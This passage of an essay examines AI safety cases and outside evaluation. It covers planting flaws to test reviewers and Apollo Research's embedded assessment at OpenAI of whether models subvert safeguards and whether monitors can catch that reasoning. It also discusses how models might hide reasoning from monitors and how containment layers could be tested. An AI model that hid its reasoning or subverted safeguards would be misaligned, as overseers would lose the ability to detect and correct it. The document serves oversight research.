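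A developer could test which effect its own safety cases have. It could plant one serious flaw, such as a shared password, in each of 20 otherwise sound cases and see how many the reviewers catch. Even if they caught all 20, they could still be missing up to about one flaw in seven, by the rule of three. If they caught only half, their approvals would provide very little assurance. The developer could also count how often a review led it to change or cancel a deployment. Safety cases are worth requiring, and in my opinion requiring them is the only defensible default for severe harms, but a company that has never rejected one has little reason to be reassured by its approvals.

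### What outside evaluators can check

Developers have good reasons not to look too hard for flaws in their own safety cases, so outside evaluators can make a large difference. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. Their first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Depending on the assessment, the evaluators can see unreleased model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible.

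Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
- Strong tests and red teaming do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

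The second and third claims depend partly on the fourth. If a model can hide its reasoning, failing to observe subversion is much weaker evidence that none took place. Apollo should therefore settle the fourth claim first, and discount the second and third if it fails. Even if all four claims hold, they don't show whether containment would protect the outside world if the monitoring failed, because they concern only the model and the monitoring.

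An outside team could test the stack's failure tolerance directly. It could choose which layers to switch off without telling the staff who operate the others, and write its own attacks so that the developer's blind spots don't shape the test. It could check the diagram of the layers against the passwords and configuration services actually in use, which takes days and doesn't require thousands of trials. It could also read the raw records of failed tests, since a developer may publish only the final, successful run. However, no outsider can confirm a failure rate of one in a billion, and a four-month visit provides little evidence about a model introduced in the fifth month.

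The terms of access limit what the public will learn. Apollo plans to publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

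Thezvi considers the four organisations good choices but points out that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. The difference matters for failure tolerance because a connection that defeats two layers at once may lie in a system that nobody thought to show the evaluators.
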